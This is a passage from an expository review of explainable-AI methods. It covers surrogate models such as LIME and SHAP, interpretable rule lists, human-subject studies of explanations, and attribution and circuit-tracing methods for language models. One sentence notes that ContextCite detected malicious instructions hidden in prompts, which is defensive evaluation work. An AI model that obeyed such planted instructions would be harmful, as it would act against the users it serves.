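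Oh defends proxies as tools for scientific discovery. He argues that if we can learn from a readable model, which only approximates the world, we can also learn from a proxy that approximates a model. His main example is a study of pancreas tissue by Klein and colleagues (2024). Explanations of their networks' predictions suggested that clusters of hormone-producing cells lie closer to fat cells in people with type 2 diabetes. The researchers then measured the distances and tested the difference statistically, accounting for age, sex and body mass index. If the explanations had been misleading, the researchers would have wasted time, but they would probably have discovered the error from the measurements.

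The analogy is weaker in a bank or a court. A readable lending model may be wrong about who will repay, but it shows exactly why an applicant was refused, because it made the decision. A proxy for an opaque model can be wrong about both repayment and the reason for the refusal, and no later experiment corrects the explanation given to a refused applicant. Oh limits his defence to scientific models that researchers can access, and leaves ethical questions aside. He wants explanations to be true within stated bounds, but admits that he has no measurable criterion for setting those bounds. His position is therefore compatible with much of what Rudin says about high-stakes decisions.

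### What a readable model costs

Even if proxies are often good enough, there is little reason to use one when a readable model would do the same job. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tabular data with meaningful features. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable results helped the team more, because they could find and correct mistakes in the data.

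Rudin's alternative to COMPAS is a list of three rules:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

For everyone else, the prediction is no arrest. A program called CORELS found this list by minimising

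(share of people misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, the three rules and COMPAS have similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff enter each piece wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to take that into account themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. If they were shown the three rules, they would easily see that the seriousness of the crime isn't included.

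COMPAS is a rather easy opponent, though. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. Matching it doesn't show that readable models can match machine learning. Zhong and colleagues provide a better comparison, with two kinds of model that combine many decision trees:

| Data | Applicants in the test | Readable rules | Random forest | Boosted trees |
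|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | About 2,090 | 71.3% | 72.5% | 73.0% |
| German credit | 200 | 75.5% | 76.5% | 75.5% |
| Kaggle loans | 96 | 84.4% | 80.2% | 83.3% |

The gaps on the two smaller data sets are at most four applicants, so they could easily be due to chance. On the FICO data, the boosted trees correctly classified 17 more applicants per thousand than the readable rules did. Zhong and colleagues conclude that readable models can replace complex ones in practice. This is plausible for credit data, but three data sets with at most 23 features each can't show that it holds more widely.

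Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease results suggest why people came to believe in a large trade-off. The tree that TREPAN extracted was nearly as accurate as the neural network, so a fairly good readable model existed, but C4.5 had not found it when learning directly from the data. Rudin criticizes programs like C4.5 for producing trees that are far from the best available. She also accepts that opaque models can help researchers along the way, for instance by showing how much accuracy is possible.

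Requiring an interpretable model can reduce accuracy much more for images and text. Rudin believes that developers can build some forms of interpretability into image classifiers without losing accuracy. But Fleisher reports that many developers think neural networks have a significant advantage in tasks such as visual recognition and translation. When Barbiero and colleagues restricted a language model to named concepts, its predictions became far worse. Rudin says she has never come across a high-stakes decision that required a fully opaque model, and *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) doubts that there are any. Both base this mainly on decisions like bail and credit, where the data fit in a table.

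Readable models have drawbacks besides any loss of accuracy. They take more expertise to build, and a company can't easily charge for three rules that anyone can copy. Zhong and colleagues worry that lenders will keep using opaque models for this reason.

Rudin discusses two regulations. One would forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. The other would only require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. On the FICO data, the ban would depend on whether 71.3% and 73.0% count as equal, and lenders and regulators could argue about that indefinitely. The reporting rule avoids that argument and makes the lender at least try a readable model. A lender that still preferred the boosted trees would have to explain why 1.7 percentage points justify giving refused applicants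 a proxy's account of the decision.

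## Whether linear proxies help people understand a model

Testing whether people learn anything about a model by reading its proxy requires experiments with people. Researchers have measured at least four outcomes: whether people like an explanation, whether they trust the model, whether they can predict its outputs, and whether they can find its faults. A good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on another, as the bank's convincing but false story about low income shows.

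In experiments published between 2016 and 2022, linear proxies helped people find faults in text and image classifiers. They also helped people predict the outputs of a classifier for tabular data, but had no measurable effect on people's predictions of a text classifier's outputs or on the decisions of professional fraud analysts. People often felt more confident with the proxies, whether or not they performed better.

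### LIME's first experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to choose between two classifiers of newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism. One had learned from the original posts to rely on words such as "Posting". For the other, the researchers had removed many such words by hand. They tested both on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects.

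| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The worse classifier scored higher on the newsgroup test, but most workers picked the better one after reading explanations of six posts. Each explanation listed at most six words. Workers did best when submodular pick had selected the posts. Lists of important words from a simpler method, which removes one word at a time, also worked, but not as well as LIME's. No workers chose without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations added to reading the posts.

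Other workers tried to repair the worse classifier by marking words that it should ignore. Ten people went first, and the researchers retrained a separate classifier from each person's choices. Five new people then worked on each of these classifiers, and five more on each of the results, which produced 250 classifiers. On average, a chain of three people took about 11 minutes in total and removed 200 words, and the resulting classifiers did much better on the web pages. The workers knew nothing about machine learning and had never seen those pages.

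Both tasks suit LIME well. The workers only had to recognise that a word like "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, so they could ignore the sizes of the weights and how the words combine. A fault is harder to spot in a list of words if the classifier uses sensible words in the wrong way.

In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier. All the wolves in its 20 training pictures were in snow and none of the huskies were, so it learned to tell them apart by the snow. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning saw ten of the classifier's predictions, including a husky in snow that it had labelled a wolf and a wolf without snow that it had labelled a husky. The students answered questions about the classifier, then saw LIME's explanations for the same ten pictures and answered again.

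| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The experiment had no control group that looked at the pictures a second time without explanations. Being asked the same question twice can suggest that the first answer was wrong, and 12 students had already thought of the snow. A second look alone probably wouldn't have led 13 more to mention it, but it may explain part of the increase. The fall in trust was justified here, but it is harder to interpret because the students never judged a good classifier. Explanations that lowered trust in every model would have produced the same result.

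### Predicting a model's outputs

Whether people can predict a model's outputs is easy to test badly, because a LIME explanation usually includes the proxy's own output, and a participant can just copy it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided the problem with two tests:

- In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again.
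- In the counterfactual test, they saw an input with the model's output and predicted the output for an edited version, first without an explanation of the original and then with one.

The researchers also chose inputs for the forward test so that the model was wrong on half of them. Participants therefore couldn't do well just by giving the right answer themselves.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had studied some computer science or statistics. Some predicted whether a neural network would classify film reviews as positive or negative, and others predicted whether a network would classify a person in census data as earning more than $50,000. Before seeing explanations, they were right about 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for census records. With LIME's explanations, accuracy rose by 1 percentage point for reviews and 11 points for census records.

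The gain on census records is statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 20 points. But Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on two kinds of data, and only this combination was significant. If none of the methods had any effect and the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about 13%. The result for reviews is also uncertain, with an interval from about −9 to +11 points. Each combination had only about four participants. Practice probably doesn't explain the gain on census records, because every group had a second look and most improved much less. A simulated user in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) also did best with LIME, although it had an explanation of the same input it was predicting.

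One of the reviews suggests why text is harder. The network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but switched to negative after the researchers replaced "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid". LIME's explanation of the original had an intercept of 0.91 and five words with weights smaller than 0.04, including the three that were replaced. Without those three, the proxy's output would still have been above 0.8, so a reader would have expected the review to stay positive. LIME had only deleted words, so it had no information about what adding "devoid" would do. Census records always have the same columns, which may make it easier to apply what one learns from one record to the next.

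### Readable weights and unusual cases

A proxy may mislead people because it is wrong about the model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by using a model that was itself linear, so the weights shown to participants were exactly right. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with the model's help. Some saw the weights, while others saw only the model's predictions. The first three experiments also varied whether the model appeared to use two features or eight, but kept its predictions the same for all the ordinary flats in the test.

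People who saw the two weights ($350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot) best predicted the model's outputs. Those who saw eight weights did worst, even compared with people who saw none. LIME's software shows ten features by default, which may be too many to help people predict a model's outputs.

Being able to predict the readable model did not make people use it better. Their own price estimates were no closer to its predictions than other participants' estimates were to those of the hidden eight-feature model. Yet everyone would have done better on average by copying their model's predictions exactly.

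The researchers also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model set far too high a price because it added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there were. People who could see this weight corrected the price less than people who couldn't, though one would expect seeing it to help them notice the problem. The same happened when the researchers repeated the experiment with prices divided by ten.

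The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where participants estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, except among participants warned that the flat had an unusual combination of rooms. The weights therefore seem to have distracted people from the flat itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning users about unusual cases, and perhaps hiding the weights until someone asks for them.

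The weights did help the researchers find the fault. They saw that the model put a very high value on bathrooms and designed the unusual flat to exploit it. This fits the results of LIME's first experiments, where participants also only had to judge the classifier. A list of weights may help someone who is looking for faults, even if it only distracts someone who is trying to price a flat.

### Data scientists who over-trusted their tools

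Data scientists are more likely than anyone else to look for faults, and they know more about models than most users do. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model trained on census data with deliberate errors. For example, the researchers had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age. Five participants used SHAP, and six used a generalised additive model (GAM), a readable model with a separate curve for each feature.

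On average, the participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems the researchers had in mind. Only four questioned the jump in predicted income at age 38, and one of the others decided it made sense because the chart clearly showed it. The participants still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

A survey of 197 people with experience of machine learning had similar results. Only 5.6% accurately described what the scores in the explanation of a single output represented, and 54.6% did not understand them at all. Many confused the scores with the model's predictions. About half of the participants saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. They were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but just as willing to deploy it. About two thirds of all participants rated the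 model as ready for use. More experienced participants read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model.

Participants who used the GAM read their charts more accurately than those who used SHAP, which gives some support to Rudin's preference for readable models, but both groups over-trusted their tools. The study shows that data scientists can miss serious faults while using SHAP. Because every participant had one tool or the other, it doesn't show whether they would have found more or fewer faults with no tool.

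### Fraud analysts

Most professionals who see an explanation are trying to make a decision about a case, and being able to predict a model's output may not help them much with that. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which how well people predicted outputs did not indicate how much explanations would help with a real task. They also describe a study in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerously low oxygen levels during surgery more accurately with a model and SHAP explanations than without either. The anaesthetists never used the model without the explanations, so the model alone may have caused the improvement.

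Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, measured the effect of showing people a model's score separately from the effect of adding an explanation. Three professional analysts reviewed online purchases that a company's model was unsure about. They were right about 62.0% of them when they saw only the details of the purchase, and 51.0% when they also saw the model's score. Adding an explanation raised this to 58.6% with LIME and 59.7% with SHAP. Explanations seemed to recover some of the accuracy lost when analysts saw the score, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

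The experiment's fraud rate was unrealistically high, at 50% compared with 15% for purchases of this kind in the company's real data. Analysts who expected the usual rate would have approved too many purchases, and the analysts caught only a quarter of the frauds when they had the score alone.

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the study with the same analysts, new purchases and the real fraud rate. They also measured the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions, with a missed fraud costing several times as much as a blocked sale of the same value. As a kind of placebo, they included some explanations that listed features at random and others that listed features that could hardly matter, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

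| What analysts saw besides the purchase | Accuracy | Revenue lost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 seconds |
| Score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 seconds |
| Score and LIME | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 seconds |
| Score and SHAP | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 seconds |
| Score and random features | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 seconds |
| Score and irrelevant features | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 seconds |

This time the score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Adding explanations to the score slowed them down and made no statistically significant difference to accuracy or lost revenue. Accuracy is a weak measure here, because an analyst who approved every purchase would have been right 85% of the time.

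The study can't rule out a small benefit, because with 500 purchases in each condition, the margin of error for a difference in accuracy is nearly five percentage points. The same three people also went through the conditions in a fixed order, with SHAP first among the explanations and the placebos last. They may have learned to ignore explanations by the time they reached the placebos. Even so, LIME did no better than a random list in this experiment, which is closer to real work than the others.

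### Liking and confidence

Asking people to rate an explanation is much easier than testing whether it helps them, but the ratings are a poor substitute. Hase and Bansal's participants rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, on a scale from 1 to 7. LIME had the highest average rating for both kinds of data, 4.8 for reviews and 5.4 for census records, although it clearly helped only with the census records. For reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −3 and +5 points, so the ratings may not predict whether an explanation helps.

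Opinions can also change from one study to the next. In 2021, the fraud analysts liked LIME least, probably because its explanations were repetitive. The explanations used only 34 of the 111 available features, and one feature appeared in about 90% of them. A year later, the same analysts were asked different questions, and they rated the information they had as high quality more often with LIME than with any other method.

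Stated trust is not much more reliable. In the first experiment on apartment prices, people were slightly more confident in a two-feature model whose weights they could see than in an eight-feature model whose weights were hidden, but they followed its predictions no more closely. When the researchers repeated the experiment, the difference in confidence was not significant.

The fraud analysts said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone and 36% with LIME. When the explanation listed random or irrelevant features, they were about as confident as with the score alone, so they could evidently tell a sensible explanation from a senseless one. Their decisions were about equally good with either kind of explanation.

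## Richer proxies and proxies for language models

People in these experiments did best with proxies that had only a few weights, but such proxies often describe a model badly. Researchers have gone beyond a single short sum by adding terms for nonlinear effects and interactions, asking a language model to write the proxy, and building proxies from parts of the network itself. These richer proxies usually match their models better, but it is less clear what a person can learn by reading them.

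### Bends and products

A hinge term, max(x − k, 0), is zero up to a chosen value k and then rises in a straight line, so a sum of hinges can bend. For the earlier model whose output is x², with x spread evenly from −1 to 1, the best straight line has an R² of 0, but two hinges that meet at zero form a V with an R² of 0.94. Adding a product term, which expresses an interaction, made the proxy for "not good" exact, but that proxy uses four numbers to describe four outputs, so it doesn't summarise them.

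In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu replaced LIME's weighted sum with a spline, a model made of hinge functions and their products. They also changed the sampling. LIME draws its altered copies widely and gives distant ones less weight, whereas their method, HF-LIME, draws them directly from the region around the input. They took this approach from LEMON, an earlier method that fits a linear proxy. They tested all three methods on five data sets, with three types of model and six kernel widths. For each explanation, they compared the proxy's probabilities with the model's on 50,000 new points near the input.

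On average, LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's and HF-LIME's was 65% lower, so better copies reduced the error more than bends did. LIME was a weak baseline in this test. In 14 of the 90 combinations, its typical error was above 0.5, which is the most a proxy could be wrong by if it always gave a probability of 0.5. The comparison with LEMON is more informative. HF-LIME's error was 32% lower than LEMON's on average, and it did at least as well as LEMON in 88 of the 90 combinations.

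Shrestha and colleagues claim that a spline is about as interpretable as a linear model, but they did not test this with people or report how many terms their proxies had. They also convert the spline back into one number per feature by combining the coefficients of its hinges. Suppose a patient's risk rises by 0.02 for every unit of blood pressure above 140, and also by 0.02 for every unit below 140. If we add the coefficients, blood pressure gets a score of 0.04, which isn't the slope on either side. The spline shows that both high and low pressure are dangerous, but a reader can't tell this from the score.

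### A proxy written by a language model

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) let OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra choose the terms. They used data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. They trained models to predict either death within six months, or death or dependency at six months, from 25 facts recorded when a patient joined the trial. For each outcome, they trained a logistic regression, a model with a separate curve for each feature and a few interactions, a sum of many decision trees, and a neural network.

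They made three flawed copies of each of these eight models, with one planted flaw per copy:

- **A subgroup with too low a risk.** Two or three conditions, such as a minimum age and a particular symptom, defined the subgroup.
- **A reversed risk factor.** For example, a symptom known to be dangerous lowered the predicted risk.
- **An implausible step.** The risk jumped at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or number of hours since the stroke.

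The models' outputs were log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is a probability. Log-odds are 0 at a probability of 50% and have no upper or lower limit, which suits a weighted sum. The subgroup flaw subtracted 1 from the log-odds, which would lower a risk of 50% to 27%.

GPT-6 Astra could run code that sent invented patients to a model and returned its predictions, but it could not see the model's parameters or any patient records. It audited each of the 32 models three times, and a typical run took 16 minutes and 12 tool calls. At the end of each run, it had to submit a proxy made of linear, hinge and product terms, along with lists of problems and unexpected relationships that a program could check. Liu and Yang fixed the rules for judging the answers before the first run.

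They compared its proxies with those of an analyst, who used ordinary least squares with two interaction terms and smooth curves for the continuous features. The table gives the average R² against the models' outputs for patients who joined the trial later.

| Model | GPT-6 Astra's proxies | Analyst's proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| Curves for each feature | 0.990 | 0.973 |
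| Sum of decision trees | 0.977 | 0.948 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 |
| All 32 models | 0.976 | 0.959 |

This is a stricter test than LIME's R² on its own altered copies, because GPT-6 Astra had never seen these patients. Its proxies were wrong by 0.126 in log-odds on average, and the analyst's by 0.186. For a patient whose risk is 50%, that is an error of about 3 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra's proxies and 5 for the analyst's.

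GPT-6 Astra's proxies were also three times as long as the analyst's, with a median of 128 terms compared with 42. About 25 of the 128 terms were products. The extra terms explained roughly 40% of the variance that the analyst's proxies had left unexplained. We can't tell from this comparison whether a language model was needed, since ordinary software might have done just as well if Liu and Yang had allowed it 128 terms.

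### Planted flaws and false alarms

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24 models. GPT-6 Astra missed the flaw in one of them, which was the smallest of the reversals. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is 80% to 99%.

Liu and Yang wrote a script to find the flaws, and it found all 24. The script had an advantage, because they knew what kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors. But GPT-6 Astra's instructions also named the three kinds of problem it should report, so the study doesn't show how well either would find a flaw that nobody had mentioned.

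The list of problems was much less reliable than the proxy. A program could check 1,089 of the reported problems, and 655 of them (60%) failed the check that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of these failures were harmless, since 412 were steps or other effects that existed but were too small to pass. Another 79 problems held for only some patients, and Liu and Yang could not find the remaining 164 (15% of the checkable reports) in the model at all.

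That 15% is an average over very different kinds of report. Only 9% of the reported steps were missing from the model, compared with 33% of the subgroups and 55% of the checkable claims that a risk factor worked in the wrong direction. A false claim of the last kind would probably alarm a doctor, who would read that the model treated a dangerous symptom as protective when it didn't.

When GPT-6 Astra found a planted flaw, it almost always listed it first. But it also reported problems in 21 of the 24 runs on models without a planted flaw, and in 11 of those runs, the first problem listed was not in the model. A hospital doesn't know in advance whether its model has a serious flaw, so it would have to check the first item. It can do this by querying the model, without any data on what happened to patients.

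GPT-6 Astra also listed 601 unexpected relationships in the unflawed models, and 11% of them held in the later patients, compared with 6% of random pairs of features. When Liu and Yang discarded the listed relationships that did not hold in the training data, 33% of the rest held in the later patients, about the same as for an ordinary regression search. A model learns some noise along with real relationships, so an accurate description of the model includes both.

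### Whether 128 terms are comprehensible

Liu and Yang say their proxies can be tested but are not "an account that a clinician reads at a glance". This seems right for a list of 128 coefficients. In the experiments on apartment prices, people predicted a model's outputs less accurately with eight weights than with two.

The formula is easier to read with some of its terms drawn as curves. Of the 25 features, 21 are yes-or-no facts that need only one term each. If a typical proxy is written without redundant terms, about 80 of its terms describe bends in the curves for the other four features: age, blood pressure, hours since the stroke, and the number of symptoms that staff could not assess. A reader could look at four curves, 21 weights and about 25 products. For a single patient there would be even less to read, because the terms for absent symptoms are zero.

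The products are probably the hardest part to follow. If "drowsy" is multiplied by age, its own weight no longer gives the effect of drowsiness, and the reader has to work out the effect separately for each age. Redrawing the formula as curves may not be enough, since the data scientists who saw curves in the census study still trusted them too much. Nobody has yet tested whether doctors can predict the models' outputs from the stroke proxies.

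A formula that only a program can follow has lost most of its purpose, because a program could just as well query the original model. By Gilpin and colleagues' definitions, the longer proxies are more complete but less interpretable. Liu and Yang report this trade-off at only two lengths, 42 terms and 128, and different authors wrote the two sets of proxies. It would be useful to know how much fidelity GPT-6 Astra could keep with ten terms.

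### Which passages a language model used

Language models can have far more inputs than a stroke patient has symptoms. A chatbot may answer a question from several articles in its prompt, and the user may want to know which sentences led to the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) fits a linear proxy for this purpose. Each feature of the proxy records whether one sentence from the articles was kept or deleted.

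ContextCite starts with a response the model has already given. It deletes random sets of sentences and calculates, for each shortened prompt, the probability f(v) that the model would give the same response. Here v is a list with 1 for each sentence kept and 0 for each sentence deleted. It then fits

log[f(v) / (1 − f(v))] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_dv_d

where d is the number of sentences. The weight wᵢ is the score of sentence i. Using log-odds avoids impossible predictions such as the probability of 1.20 that one of the proxies for "not good" gave.

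In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored 98 sentences after running the model on only 32 shortened prompts. Ordinary least squares could not determine the 98 weights, because infinitely many sets would fit the 32 outputs perfectly. ContextCite uses the Lasso, which sets most weights to zero and works if only a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this was usually true for summaries and answers to questions. Unlike LIME, ContextCite has no kernel. Each sentence has an even chance of being deleted, so the proxy describes prompts that have lost about half of their sentences, which may be quite different from the original.

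The researchers tested the scores by deleting the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how much less likely the response became. They also checked whether the scores correctly ranked the effects of random deletions. With 32 shortened prompts, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives tested, including the network's attention weights and the similarity in meaning between each sentence and the response. When the researchers hid malicious instructions in the prompts, ContextCite gave these the highest score more than 95% of the time. This is an easy case for a linear proxy, because one hidden instruction can change the response by itself.

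ContextCite's scores concern what caused the model's answer, and a sentence may cause an answer without being good evidence for it. If a model misreads a sentence and answers wrongly, ContextCite should give that sentence a high score even though it doesn't support the answer. A user who mistook the scores for ordinary citations could then trust a false answer more. *SelfCite*, a 2025 paper, describes a simple rule for choosing citations from the scores, which makes this distinction easy to forget.

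### Passages that repeat or depend on each other

Suppose two articles in a prompt both contain the answer. The log-odds of the response are 3 if the prompt includes at least one of them and −3 if it includes neither, which correspond to probabilities of 95% and 5%. If all four combinations of including or deleting each article are equally common, the best linear proxy is −1.5 + 3 × (first article) + 3 × (second article). It predicts that deleting one article from the full prompt will lower the log-odds by 3, but they stay at 3.

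The simplest alternative, called leave-one-out, is to delete each passage in turn. It gives both articles a score of 0, as with the review that contained both "excellent" and "superb". That score is correct for a user who wants to shorten the prompt by one article, but it doesn't mean that the model ignored them. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes ContextCite as an approximation to leave-one-out scores, but here ContextCite gives 3 and leave-one-out gives 0, so the description holds only when passages don't interact much.

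Leave-one-out takes a lot of compute for long prompts because the model has to run once for every passage. Computing the scores on a smaller language model is faster, but *AttriBoT* finds that smaller models give scores less faithful to the original. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which the number of runs depends on the accuracy required and not on the length of the prompt. The method fades words out gradually instead of deleting them, and writes the change in the output as a series of increasingly complicated terms. If the later terms shrink fast enough, a property the paper calls stability, a modest number of runs along random directions can estimate every leave-one-out score within a stated error.

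Liaw and colleagues object that proxies like ContextCite's have no such guarantee and can fail when passages interact. Their own guarantee depends on stability, which they checked on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. It covers only the accuracy of the leave-one-out scores, so the two articles that repeat each other would both still get scores near 0. The method also needs gradients, so nobody could use it on a model that only answers queries.

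A proxy can also include interactions. *ProxySPEX* (2025) first fits a sum of decision trees to a language model's outputs on versions of a prompt with different parts removed. It then converts the trees into a list of terms, each for a single part of the input or a combination of parts, and keeps the largest. The shortened list is a proxy for the trees, which are themselves a proxy for the model. About 200 terms were enough to match the fidelity of the full list on a text sentiment task and an image description task. That is more than the 128 terms in a typical stroke proxy, even though the 200 terms describe the model on only one input.

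All these proxies have to be refitted for every new prompt. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) tries to avoid this with a method that learns from many examples how to turn a network's attention weights into scores, then applies what it learned to new prompts. This saves time but requires access to the network's internals.

### Replacing parts of the network

A proxy fitted only to a network's outputs has no information about how the network reaches them. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, built a proxy for a language model's internal steps. These models process text in layers. In each layer, a part called attention moves information between words, and a block of artificial neurons then transforms it. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things.

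Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the neuron blocks. Its units are inactive most of the time, and many respond to something recognisable, such as the word "digital" or a number that ends in 6. They call these units features, so a feature in their work is part of the network's internal state, not its input. Replacing the neurons with the transcoder produces a replacement model.

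For a small 18-layer model, they trained a transcoder with 10 million features. The replacement model's most likely next word matched the original's in 50% of the tests. They tested only cases where the original was right but less than 80% confident, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text. Still, a replacement that differs from the original in half of these cases is a poor basis for explaining it.

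For each prompt they study, they therefore build a local replacement model with two changes. They run the original model on the prompt, record where its attention moved information and the factors that rescaled numbers between layers, and hold both fixed. They also add an error term wherever the transcoder is wrong. If the neurons output 5 and the transcoder outputs 4.2, the error term is 0.8. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original for this prompt. This match isn't evidence that its features are right, because the error terms would produce it even with a bad transcoder.

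Fixing the attention pattern also makes the direct effects between features linear. The input to a feature t is

hₜ = Σ aₛwₛₜ

where the sum covers earlier features, the words of the prompt and the error terms. aₛ is how active the source s is, and wₛₜ is the weight of its connection to t on this prompt. Each term aₛwₛₜ can be read like a term in a linear proxy. The whole model is still not linear, because a feature becomes active only if its input passes a threshold. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* had already used a similar approach on GPT-2 Small, a much smaller language model.

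### Reading and testing the graph

The terms form a graph of connected features, which can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues remove the features that influence the output least. The table shows the result for one prompt that asks for an acronym. Their completeness score measures how much of the important input in the graph comes from features rather than error terms, and everything they remove counts as error.

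| Features and other nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

This score differs from Gilpin and colleagues' completeness, but it is one of the few measurements of how much an explanation of a language model loses as it gets shorter. The shortest graph has fewer nodes than a typical stroke proxy has terms, but it leaves out over 40% of the important input. The researchers also group related features by hand to fit the diagram on a page, which loses more information.

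One diagram shows Claude 3.5 Haiku calculating 36 + 59 in parallel paths. One path computes the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, while others estimate the size of the sum. Together they give 95. The diagram makes a claim about how the model works, so changing the output of one path should have a predictable effect. When the researchers reversed the activity of the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as though it had added 9 and 9 but kept the right tens digit. Reversing "ends in 9" should have produced an answer ending in 2, but the model answered 91. The interventions support the existence of separate paths but not every detail of what the features do.

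They also tested many pairs of features and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the actual effect of switching the first feature off. When they disturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way, the responses were fairly similar one layer later but diverged quickly over the following layers. A connection between neighbouring layers is therefore more trustworthy than a long chain. In the individual case studies, the researchers usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect, so a success there is weaker evidence than it seems.

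The fixed attention pattern hides some of the most interesting steps. For a multiple-choice question asking when the Second World War ended, the graph shows that the model answered "B" because it had marked B as correct, but not how it recognised 1945 as the correct year. The interventions can't reveal this either, since they also keep attention fixed. The graphs also omit inactive features, even though a model may answer a question because something has switched off its "can't answer" features.

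A more readable transcoder can also misrepresent the process. In the comparison "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to…", features for Copenhagen and Denmark seem to strengthen each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder merges these repeated steps into one, which shortens the graph but makes it wrong if the original model works through the longer chain. The method can still provide evidence that no set of queries could, because it describes internal steps that researchers can change. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) is a software library that lets others make such graphs and interventions, and it has been tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

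### Familiar and unfamiliar data

A proxy may also agree with a network on familiar inputs and then fail on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small language models whose data they could control. They trained one network to close brackets in the right order, in strings with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. It did this almost perfectly, even for arrangements it had never seen, but was right about 75% of the time when the nesting was deeper than in training.

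They then simplified the network's attention so that it compared as few as four numbers at each position. The simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements but did considerably worse on new ones. Someone who studied the simplified network would have concluded that the original could not handle new arrangements.

A different simplification by Friedman and colleagues had the opposite fault. It made the network give all attention to the bracket it had scored highest, instead of spreading its attention. This proxy matched the original on new arrangements but did slightly better on deeper nesting, so it would have overstated the original's ability. A proxy that matches the model on one kind of new input may therefore not match it on another.

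They found a similar gap in larger networks that predicted the next character of computer code. After training on Java, the simplified networks matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go, though not on more deeply nested Java. The gap was largest where the network had to copy a name from earlier in the code. When they simplified one part that seems to do this copying, agreement on repeated names fell to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages.

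A likely reason is that a simplification keeps whatever varies most in the data used to make it. Something that matters only in unusual cases may vary little in familiar data, so the simplification discards it. Least squares has the same weakness, which is why the proxy fitted to all 1,000 reviews got "not good" wrong. Adding unfamiliar data to the fit might help, but only if someone can anticipate what kind the model will receive.

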